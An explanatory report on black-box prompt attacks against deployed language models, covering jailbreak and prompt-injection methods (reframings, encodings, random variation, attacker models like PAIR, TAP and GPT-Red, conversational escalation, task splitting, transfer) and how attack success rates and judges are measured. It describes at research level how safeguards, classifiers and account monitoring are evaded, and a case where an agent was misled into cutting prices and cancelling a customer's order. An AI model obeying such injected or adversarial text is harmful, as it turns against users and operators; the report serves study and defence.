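# Black-box prompt attacks on deployed language models and how far their risk can be bounded

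## What is a black-box prompt attack?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and sell access through a chat window or an API, which lets other software send requests. They also try to prevent some uses, such as help with weapons or malware. A black-box prompt attack is an attempt to defeat those measures using only the prompt, the text a user sends. The attacker cannot look inside the system. They can only send a prompt, read the reply and, if it is a refusal, change the prompt and try again.

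*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between hazards, attacks and risk. A hazard is a kind of harm, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy. An attack is a mechanism for getting the model to contribute to that harm, such as role-play or encoding. Risk combines the likelihood of the harmful outcome with its severity. Any attack can be used for many hazards, and a very effective attack may carry little risk if it yields only trivial results.

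### The system under attack

The attacker usually interacts with a model that has several other components around it. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model receives before anything the user writes. Keeping it secret offers little protection, since attackers can sometimes infer it or find a leaked copy, and Anthropic publishes its own.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. The model is also protected by classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that check requests and replies during a conversation and block those that look harmful. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a harmful one would have to look very clearly safe to get through.

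Many deployments also give the model tools, such as web search, a code runner or access to company files. Tools change what a successful attack can do. In *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, Kumari relays Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether it triggered automated actions, rather than by the technique. Tools also give attackers a second way to reach the model, because the model reads whatever the tools return.

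The last layer is account monitoring, which can work after the reply has gone out. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI runs automated detection over what users write and how they behave, assesses flagged accounts and conversations, and can revoke access. The layers also interact. Under the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests. Two people who send the same prompt may therefore be attacking different systems.

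Published test results often cover only part of this stack. The jailbreak figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from testing the model without the classifiers that protect it in production, and the company presents them as a measure of one layer.

The same prompt can also produce a refusal one time and an answer the next, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same type of response (refusal, partial help or full compliance). Even at temperature zero,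 where the model always takes the most likely token, the type of response varied between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this remaining variation partly to rounding in the hardware and partly to inconsistency in the model that graded the replies.

The models tested were small and open, the requests were plain ones with no attack applied, and responses to requests for copyrighted text varied far more than the rest. The percentages are probably a poor guide to the largest commercial systems. But any system that samples its replies can respond differently to the same prompt, so one refusal is weak evidence that a prompt does not work.

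### What the attacker can see

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the target model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, defines a white-box attacker as one who has the model's parameters, architecture and gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the service and see its outputs. This restriction covers only the target model, so black-box attackers may still adapt their prompts over many rounds and practise on a substitute model of their own.

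Black-box attackers differ in how much of the target's output they can see. Earlier research on image classifiers distinguished attackers who see a confidence score for every label from those who see only the winning label. *Blacklight* (2020) notes that the number of queries an attack needs varies greatly with how much the target returns. Hiding the scores does not stop the attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) showed how to build a replacement score by adding random noise to the image many times, recording how highly the target label ranks each time, and averaging the results.

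A black-box attacker of a language model sees the most when the service shows token probabilities along with the full reply, as some do. Some definitions of "black-box" exclude these probabilities, but this report counts them as visible output wherever the service shows them to ordinary users. Other attackers see only the text of the reply, and those with the least information learn only whether the system blocked the request. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tests attackers of this last kind, who see only a routing decision.

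*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) compares levels of black-box access by how many bits of information, *I*, the visible parts of a reply carry about whether the attack is succeeding. At best, an attacker needs about log(1/ε)/*I* queries, where ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. If the reply carries almost no information, the number rises to roughly 1/ε. With ε at one in a thousand, an attacker who gains half a bit per query needs about 20 queries, while one who gains almost nothing needs about a thousand.

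Real services fall between the grades. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), the system holds back the model's text until a separate check has passed it, and the attacker sees either the released reply or a refusal. The attacker may be unable to tell which layer refused, but developers sometimes reveal this for good reasons. For example, Fable 5 notifies users when a classifier has blocked a request, which helps honest customers but also shows attackers what stopped them.

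### Jailbreaks, injections and other distinctions

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation in which the user, who is the attacker, gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who plants instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as a web page, an email or a document. OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, but this report uses "prompt injection" only for planted instructions.

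A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one works on most harmful requests in a whole domain. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most. The difference had practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for all users for more than two weeks. It argued that the technique was narrow, that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

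Attacks can also be static, with text fixed in advance, or adaptive, changing in response to the target's replies. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes attackers who do not know that a defence exists, those who know that there is one, and those who know its exact rule and can search for a way round it. Its experiments replay fixed attacks, so, like every test built on a fixed list of prompts, they cover only uninformed attackers. The paper does not claim that its defence withstands the best-informed attackers.

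### A formal definition

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Trojan Example*, define a black-box jailbreak attack as a procedure that has only query access to a model and constructs a prompt x′ such that

Pr[ M(x′) ∈ Y_unsafe | u ∈ U ] ≥ τ

For example, a publisher might run a chatbot that discusses a new detective novel and instruct it never to reveal the murderer.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
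|---|---|---|
| U | the set of forbidden requests | every way of asking for the murderer's name |
| u | one forbidden request | "Who did it?" |
| x′ | the prompt the attacker actually sends | any message at all, however long or odd |
| M(x′) | the system's reply, which varies from draw to draw | one answer from the chatbot |
| Y_unsafe | the set of replies that fulfil the forbidden request | every reply that gives the murderer away |
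| τ | the lowest success probability that counts as an attack | say, 0.05 |

The probability on the left is the elicitation probability of x′, the chance that sending this prompt once gets the forbidden output. If a message gets the model to reveal the murderer in one reply out of 15, it is an attack at τ = 0.05 but not at τ = 0.1. A probabilistic definition suits the way these systems work. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes the related point that judging their robustness involves comparing whole distributions of possible replies, whereas a single output is enough for a classifier.

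The definition is less precise than its notation suggests. Someone has to decide which replies belong to Y_unsafe, including whether a heavy hint about the butler counts. τ also has no natural value; the definition requires only that it be "non-trivial". Liu and colleagues also treat an attack as successful once the model has produced unsafe content for at least one adversarial prompt. This is a weaker test, because a single success can occur even when the elicitation probability is very low.

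### The missing distance limit

The definition places no condition on x′, which need not resemble u, be short, or make sense to a human reader. The corresponding definition for images is much stricter. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), the attacker starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and must produce a misclassified version within a maximum number of queries and a maximum distance from the original.

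A common distance limit for attacks on images is 8/255. Each colour value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range, which a person would hardly notice. The set of images within this limit is astronomically large, but anyone can check whether a given image belongs to it, so two researchers looking for the worst case are searching the same set.

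Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the limit made sense for images but does not carry over to language models. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right, so the altered image has to stay close enough to the original to keep the same correct label. A forbidden output from a language model is forbidden whatever the prompt was, so there is no original prompt the attacker has to stay close to. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) had already given a more practical reason. Small changes to an image matter because people don't notice them, but no human checks the prompts that go into a language model, so an attacker gains little by being inconspicuous.

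The limit on how much an attacker may change an image gave researchers a shared problem to work on, and there is no equivalent for prompts. The limit was a convention that real attackers could always have ignored. Rando and colleagues accept that robustness within it was necessary for security but never sufficient, and they add that even this restricted problem remains largely unsolved.

Each obvious way to define the set of prompts an attacker may use has a drawback. Allowing every possible prompt makes the worst case well defined, but nobody can search that set, and the worst case is probably bad anyway. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The full set also includes prompts that hardly seem to be attacks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just pasted in. A smaller set, such as all prompts within a few edits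 of a known one, allows exact statements, but real attackers have no reason to stay inside it. Most of the difficulties in limiting the risk of prompt attacks come from having to choose this set.

### What would it mean to bound the risk?

An upper limit on risk needs a unit, and there are at least three candidates. One is the single prompt, for which risk is measured by the elicitation probability, the chance that sending the prompt once produces the forbidden output. This is the easiest measure to obtain but the least useful for judging security, because attackers try multiple prompts and can send each one repeatedly.

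Risk measured per attacker is the chance that someone with a given number of attempts succeeds at least once. OpenAI reports some Astra results this way, counting the model as passing only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. The choice of unit greatly affects how a result looks. On OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged over single queries. On an outside benchmark from the testing firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks, so the unit explains only part of the gap, but without the units a reader could easily mistake a per-query rate for a per-attacker one.

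A count of failures per year of deployment covers everyone who uses the system. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* refers to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million people each sent ten prompts a day, they would send 365 billion prompts a year, and a failure rate of one in a billion would still produce 365 failures. These failures would not be randomly distributed, because people who look for failures are the most likely to find them. The system also changes during the year. Within weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without announcing it.

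This third unit is the one that governments and the public presumably care about, and it is the furthest from what a laboratory can measure directly. Can evidence about single prompts, or about a few hundred hired attackers, justify an upper bound on what will happen over a year of real use?

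## How do attackers find a prompt that works?

Most black-box attacks search by trial and error, in a loop like this:

```
notes  = empty
prompt = first attempt at the goal                    (propose)
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    reply = send prompt to the target                 (query)
    score = judge(goal, reply)                        (judge)
    if score counts as success: return prompt
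    add prompt, reply and score to notes
    prompt = keep, revise or replace, using notes     (keep or revise)
return failure
```

A person can do all of this by hand. In an automated attack, one language model may write the prompts and another may judge the replies. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) split five published attacks into modules much like these steps and swapped the modules one at a time. The module that writes the prompts affected success the most. The rules for repairing a failed prompt, and for deciding when to retry or start again, mattered less.

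The main families of attack fill in the steps differently. The query counts below are rough.

| Family | What changes between attempts | Feedback used | Queries to the target | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reframings and encodings | Only the choice of template | None | One per template | Filters and refusal training that cover known templates |
| Random variation | Spelling, capitals or an added ending | Whether an attempt succeeded | From a few to 10,000 | Limits on attempts; filters for garbled text |
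| Rewriting by a second model | The wording and framing of the whole prompt | The full reply and a score | Often under 100 | Strong refusal training; filters help only partly |
| Gradual escalation | The next message in a conversation | All the replies so far | Roughly 10 to 50 | Checks on whole conversations; a short memory |
| Task splitting | How the task is divided | Whether the model answered each part | At least one per part | Monitoring across conversations and accounts |
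| Transfer | Nothing, once the prompt exists | Replies from a substitute model | As few as one | A target much more robust than the substitute |
| Prompt injection | Text planted in what the model reads | The agent's behaviour, live or in rehearsal | From one to thousands | Limits on what untrusted text can trigger |

The table leaves out success rates on purpose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare the published rates of multi-turn attacks, because the studies used different requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules.

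### Fixed reframings and encodings

The simplest attacks require almost no searching. A reframing places the forbidden request inside a story, a role or a claim of special authority. An encoding changes the request's form, for example by translating it into a cipher or a language that is rare online. People share templates of both kinds, so an attacker only has to paste in a request.

Two standard explanations of why this works are competing objectives and mismatched generalization, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) credit to Wei and colleagues in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions, but also to refuse some requests. A good reframing makes these objectives conflict, for example by giving the model a role it can only keep up by answering. Mismatched generalization arises because a model learns to read many languages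 and formats from its enormous training text, but its safety training uses a much narrower range of examples. It may therefore understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse.

If the second explanation is right, encodings should work best on capable models, because a model has to decode a request before it can comply. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions and found roughly this pattern. Writing the questions in Base64, a standard encoding that represents data as letters and digits, succeeded on 49% of them for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 and on 15% or fewer for every other model. Translating them into Zulu succeeded on 76% for GPT-4 but 18% for Vicuna, a small open model.

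Fixed templates are also the easiest attacks to stop. One popular role-play template worked on 99% of the questions for GPT-3.5 but on none for Llama 3. Llama 3 answered 39% of them when asked plainly, so the template made it less likely to answer, probably because its training had led it to refuse the template itself. Another attack, which starts from a hand-written template and improves it by random search, succeeded on every question against DeepSeek-V3, but a filter called PromptGuard could cut its success rate to zero.

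### Random variation

An attacker can also keep the same request and change only how it is typed. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and swaps characters, sends the result, and repeats until a reply gives the forbidden help. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this on 159 harmful requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered, with 41% within 100 variations, and with 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000. A run of 100 variations on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

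The search seems to work by creating many different chances to succeed, rather than by discovering special misspellings that switch off the safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the successful changes and the content of the requests, and when they sent successful text prompts again, the prompts produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time. Some of the variety comes from the model's own random sampling, but the altered spelling matters more. On the three models compared, sending 500 variations of a request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as sending the unaltered request 500 times.

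The number of attempts therefore matters little unless the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this variety must come from how the attack encodes the request or from randomness in the target or its defences. If neither varies, every attempt gives the same result. Studies disagree on how fast success grows with the number of differing attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects a clean one.

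Random variation also combines well with other attacks. Hughes and colleagues began each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. This prefix alone worked on 6.3% of requests. Adding it to random variation cut the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests from 6,000 to 274.

Garbled text is easy to spot, and so is an account that sends thousands of versions of one question. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes LIAR, a variant that avoids garbled text. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write many natural-sounding continuations of the harmful request, and sends each one to the target. The attack succeeds if any reply is unsafe. Averaged over six target models, most of them old and open, it succeeded on 33% of requests with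 one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. GPT-2 writes each continuation in less than a tenth of a second.

Beetham and colleagues also derive a limit of D/(N − 1) on how far LIAR falls short of an ideal attacker, where N is the number of continuations and D measures how much the ideal attacker's writing would differ from GPT-2's. If GPT-2 would almost never produce the best prompts, D is large and the guarantee is weak. A defender would need a limit on what the ideal attacker can achieve, which the formula does not provide.

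The same analysis offers another account of why safety training fails. Such training typically rewards safe replies, while a jailbreak in effect optimises for unsafe ones when the model is in use. Beetham and colleagues define a margin, which they call the Safety-Net, between what a fully unsafe model would produce and what an attacker can still get from a safety-trained one. The difference between the unsafe and safe rewards varies from reply to reply, and the margin can be no wider than the spread of those differences. On this account, a reward that barely separates harmful replies from harmless ones can provide only a little protection. In proof-of-concept experiments, the margin correlated with measured attack success.

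### Rewriting by a second model

A refusal often reveals more than that the prompt failed. It may show which part of the request triggered the refusal, or that the model went along with the story and refused only the last detail. Random variation doesn't use this information, but PAIR, introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), gives it to a second language model.

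The attacking model receives the goal and a general approach, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and writes a prompt. A judge scores the target's reply. If the score doesn't count as a success, the prompt, reply and score go back to the attacking model, which generates a suggested improvement and a new prompt. The attacking model's context includes every earlier attempt, while each prompt starts a new conversation with the target. Chao and colleagues generally ran 30 of these searches in parallel for up to three rounds each, a maximum of 90 queries. They had found that many short searches worked better than a few long ones.

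PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests against the GPT-4 of the time, with an average of 24 queries per success, but on only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. GCG, a white-box attack that uses a model's gradients to build a string of odd-looking tokens, used about 256,000 queries per request on open models.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In each round, the attacking model writes several variations of a prompt, and an evaluating model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and the highest-scoring prompts become the starting points for the next round. On one set of requests to GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% with an average of 29 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 38. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP without branching and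 then without pruning, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Removing branching cut the success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning kept the success rate within 12 percentage points of the full method's but nearly doubled the number of queries.

Prompts of this kind read like ordinary requests and differ from one another, so a filter has no fixed pattern to learn. When Chu and colleagues applied all eight of their defences together, PAIR and TAP each still succeeded more than 15% of the time.

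These early systems used off-the-shelf models as attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model specifically for attacking. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practised against a varied group of defending models. It was rewarded whenever it attacked one successfully, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting and finishing their original tasks. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models. Early versions tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when they had only one defender to attack, but learned to probe each defender for its own weaknesses when they faced many.

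Wallace and colleagues also measured how much the feedback helps. They gave an untrained attacking model a fixed number of queries and had it either make independent attempts or repeatedly refine one attack. Refinement succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red often receives more information than an ordinary attacker would, including token probabilities and sometimes a full record of what the defender did, so its results probably overstate what an outsider could do with the same number of queries.

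### Escalation over a conversation

The attacks described so far look for a single prompt, but an attacker can also approach the goal in stages over a conversation. Crescendo, introduced by Russinovich and colleagues, opens with a harmless question on a related subject. Each later message refers to the model's last reply and asks it to go slightly further. The model writes most of the objectionable material itself, and its earlier replies stay in the context and shape the next one. If the model refuses, the attacker goes back and edits the failed message to try a different step, which removes the refusal from the conversation.

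A filter that checks only the user's messages will find little wrong with them. In manual tests in 2024, with at most four attempts per task, Crescendo got every chat system tested to do nearly every forbidden task on the list. The attack depends on the model remembering the conversation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that systems that keep little or no conversation history resist it better, but few companies would want to sell a chatbot with that limitation.

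Newer models resist these attacks better, but how much better depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues gave five multi-turn attacks the same budget of ten interactions and counted a success only when three judges agreed. Against GPT-5, Crescendo succeeded on 18.3% of requests, and X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating models to plan and revise the conversation, succeeded on 25.2%. Chain of Attack succeeded on 11.3%, down from 81.1% with its original budget and judge. Much of that higher score came from a larger budget and a more lenient judge.

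Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of commercial models. It covers 15 closed models, tested with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The results for six of them show that one kind of test poorly predicts the other.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
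| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but fails more than twice as often in conversation. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, halved its multi-turn failures. The three Amazon models did better in conversation than on single prompts, which suggests that extra turns don't always help the attacker. The single-prompt and conversation tests used different collections of attacks, and Cisco chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, so the gaps reflect the choice of attacks as well as the number of turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) offers a closer comparison because its single-turn attacks had the same harmful aims as its conversations.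 The conversations exposed more failures than the single-turn attacks, and longer conversations exposed more than shorter ones.

Cisco's earlier tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had similar results. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that multi-turn success rates ranged from about 26% to 93%, two to ten times the single-turn rates. Both sets of figures need some care, partly because the 2026 study tested models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product and predates the release of Fable 5. The study is good evidence that single-prompt tests miss a real weakness, but it is less reliable for estimating how often a current product fails.

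### Splitting the task

Escalation still ends with one reply that a judge could recognise as harmful, but an attacker can sometimes avoid producing such a reply by dividing the work. One way is to split the wording of a forbidden question across several turns, so that the model puts the question together. *SoK* lists research on this technique among other multi-turn attacks. The other way is to divide the task into parts that each have an innocent use, then combine the answers outside the conversation. The parts can go to different accounts or even different companies' models.

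The first version ends with a harmful reply, which a classifier on the model's output can catch, but the second may never produce one. Suppose someone wants the murderer's name from the detective-novel chatbot, and asks in separate conversations which characters have alibis, who inherits and who owned the weapon. Each answer might be acceptable alone, but together they identify the murderer. If success is defined by a single prompt and its reply, this would not count as a successful attack.

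Refusing every part would mean refusing many honest users, so the realistic defence is to look for patterns across conversations and accounts. That is harder when the attacker spreads the questions widely, and impossible for any single company if the other parts went to a competitor. The attacker must know enough to divide the task sensibly and combine the results, so splitting probably helps experts more than novices.

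### Transfer from another model

An attacker who fears detection or lacks the budget for thousands of queries can search on a different model and send only the finished prompt to the real target. The attacker can use gradients if that other model is open, which makes the search white-box, though the final attack is still black-box.

In an early test, Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on Vicuna and tried them on other models. GCG's odd-looking strings worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and never on Claude 2. PAIR's readable prompts worked 27% of the time on GPT-4 but also never worked on Claude 2.

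More recent evidence suggests that attacks transfer much better from robust models to weaker ones than in the other direction. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected successful attacks on 13 models and tried a sample of them on the other models. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, never worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could reuse a successful attack on other models, which may exaggerate transfer overall but would not easily explain such a large difference between the two directions.

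Practicing on a weak open model therefore does little to prepare an attacker for the most robust systems. But an attack that works on one of those systems threatens many others, including other companies' products.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can use any of these searches to write a prompt injection. The target is usually an agent, a model that can take actions through tools. Attackers often cannot see how the agent responds, so it helps to rehearse the attack first. In one test, OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red got the real system to cut a price to 50 cents, sell a new item worth over $100 for the same amount and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false information to make a message appear to come from an administrator.

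Injections exploit the fact that language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. OpenAI trains its models to follow a hierarchy in which developers outrank users and users outrank anything a tool returns. A successful injection makes low-ranking text look more authoritative. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks they collected into 27 strategies, and the one with the highest success rate imitated the model's own reasoning. GPT-Red learned the same strategy during training.

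The best public data come from competitions run by Gray Swan, which pays people to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates near 100% across a range of models and scenarios in one contest. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later one, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

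The later figures, which look far lower, count individual attempts. By scenario, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and even Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

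Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the contest was harder than reality in one way, because each attack had only a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, which seems too strong because a more skilled or better-funded group could have done better under the same rules.

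Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. The report also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that runs agents in real products. Contests like this test systems closer to the ones people use.

OpenAI has made progress with GPT-5.6, which it trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, but the model's resistance depends a lot on the attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human attacks from the competition when Wallace and colleagues replayed them. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded, even though the model lacked the extra protections of a finished product. On the hardest attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%,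 though grading errors account for some of the failures. GPT-Red had also helped train the model, so an attacker with different methods might find more attacks that work.

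## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack obtains the forbidden help. Calculating it requires at least five choices: which requests to include, how many attempts to allow for each, who judges the replies, how much help counts as success, and which version and settings of the system to test. Each choice can change the result a great deal, and published studies often don't report all of them.

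### One set of data, three rates

Suppose the publisher of the detective novel gives its chatbot ten plot secrets to keep and hires five testers to attack it. Each tester tries ten times to extract each secret, which makes 500 attempts. The first tester gets the murderer's name six times and the second gets it three times. The third gets the weapon's hiding place once, and the other two get nothing.

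| Unit | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that worked | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Secrets that somebody extracted | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Testers who extracted something | 3 | 5 | 60% |

All three figures are correct. The 2% measures how often a typical message succeeds, and it would probably stay about the same if the testers sent more messages. The other two can only rise with more attempts. A publisher afraid of a leak should care most about the 60%, because one successful reader can tell everyone else.

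Researchers sometimes compare rates that use different units. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examine a test of two attacks on Llama 2. One attack, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, scored 89%, and GCG scored 31%. The first attack collected 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got only one reply. With 392 attempts, even a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% has a 98% chance of working at least once.

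Chouldechova and colleagues then tested simple repetition by sending 160 forbidden questions to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack and at a very high temperature. The model answered 83% of the questions at least once. In the original study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on that model with about the same number of attempts, and most scored below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the judges were not identical. Repetition is also less effective on some other models, where Hughes and colleagues found that varying the spelling worked several times as often as repetition. Still, an attack that gets 50 attempts should be called sophisticated only if it beats 50 plain repetitions.

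Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates must estimate the same quantity, just as a medical trial would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, and each must measure that quantity accurately. To make the quantity explicit, they define a threat model with three parts: the true criterion for success, the distribution of harmful requests that matter, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A real study replaces the distribution with a finite list of requests, which may not represent it well, and the true criterion with a judge, which can make mistakes.

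### Are the requests harmful?

The 160 questions came from 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them got an answer without any attack. This doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards were very poor, because the list includes mild requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had reported their highest success rate for questions about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten questions in that category, two were harmless, seven were borderline, and one called for an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

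Harmless requests inflate the attack success rate and can also distort a ranking of models, because a model that sensibly answers the dating question scores worse than one that refuses it.

### How judges go wrong

Researchers rarely read every reply themselves, and the language model that usually acts as judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge counts as a success for the attacker. A false negative is a real success that the judge misses. On average, the effect on the reported rate is

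reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

A judge that misses successes makes a system look safer than it is. The judge that the research organisation FAR.AI used for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed about a quarter of true successes. With no false positives, such a judge would measure a true success rate of 20% as 15%. False positives make a system look less safe, and they can outnumber real successes when those are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report 5.9%, and about 85% of the successes it counts will be false positives.

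Using the same judge for two systems doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. In practice, one research team found that its judges often mistook a safe reply typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

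The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model. The reported success rate of I-GCG, a white-box attack, ranged from 6% to 88%. All three judges were small open models, and the best current models would probably disagree less. Some of the judges' mistakes were basic. For example, one attacked model was asked how to secretly mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices but explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, and the judge counted this as a success.

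Davis and colleagues propose reversing the judge's question. One model receives only the reply and infers what request it would answer. Another writes five decoys, similar requests that ask for something different. A third step compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks whichever matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most comparisons. On I-GCG, this method narrowed the range of success rates across judges from 82 percentage points to 12.

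The method is deliberately cautious, so it tends to miss successes, especially harmful replies too incomplete to reveal what the attacker wanted. Davis and colleagues derive an upper limit of r/(1 − a) on the true success rate, where r is the share of replies from which the method correctly recovers the request and a is the largest share of real successes it could miss. If r is 30% and a is 40%, the true rate could be as high as 50%. In practice, estimating a means paying people to label replies.

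*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four open models under five methods of attack, one of which was asking repeatedly. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only the replies that an earlier judge had already called harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The result therefore applies to hard cases, and the judges would presumably do much better on the full set of replies an attack produces. The study also can't measure how many real successes the earlier judge missed.

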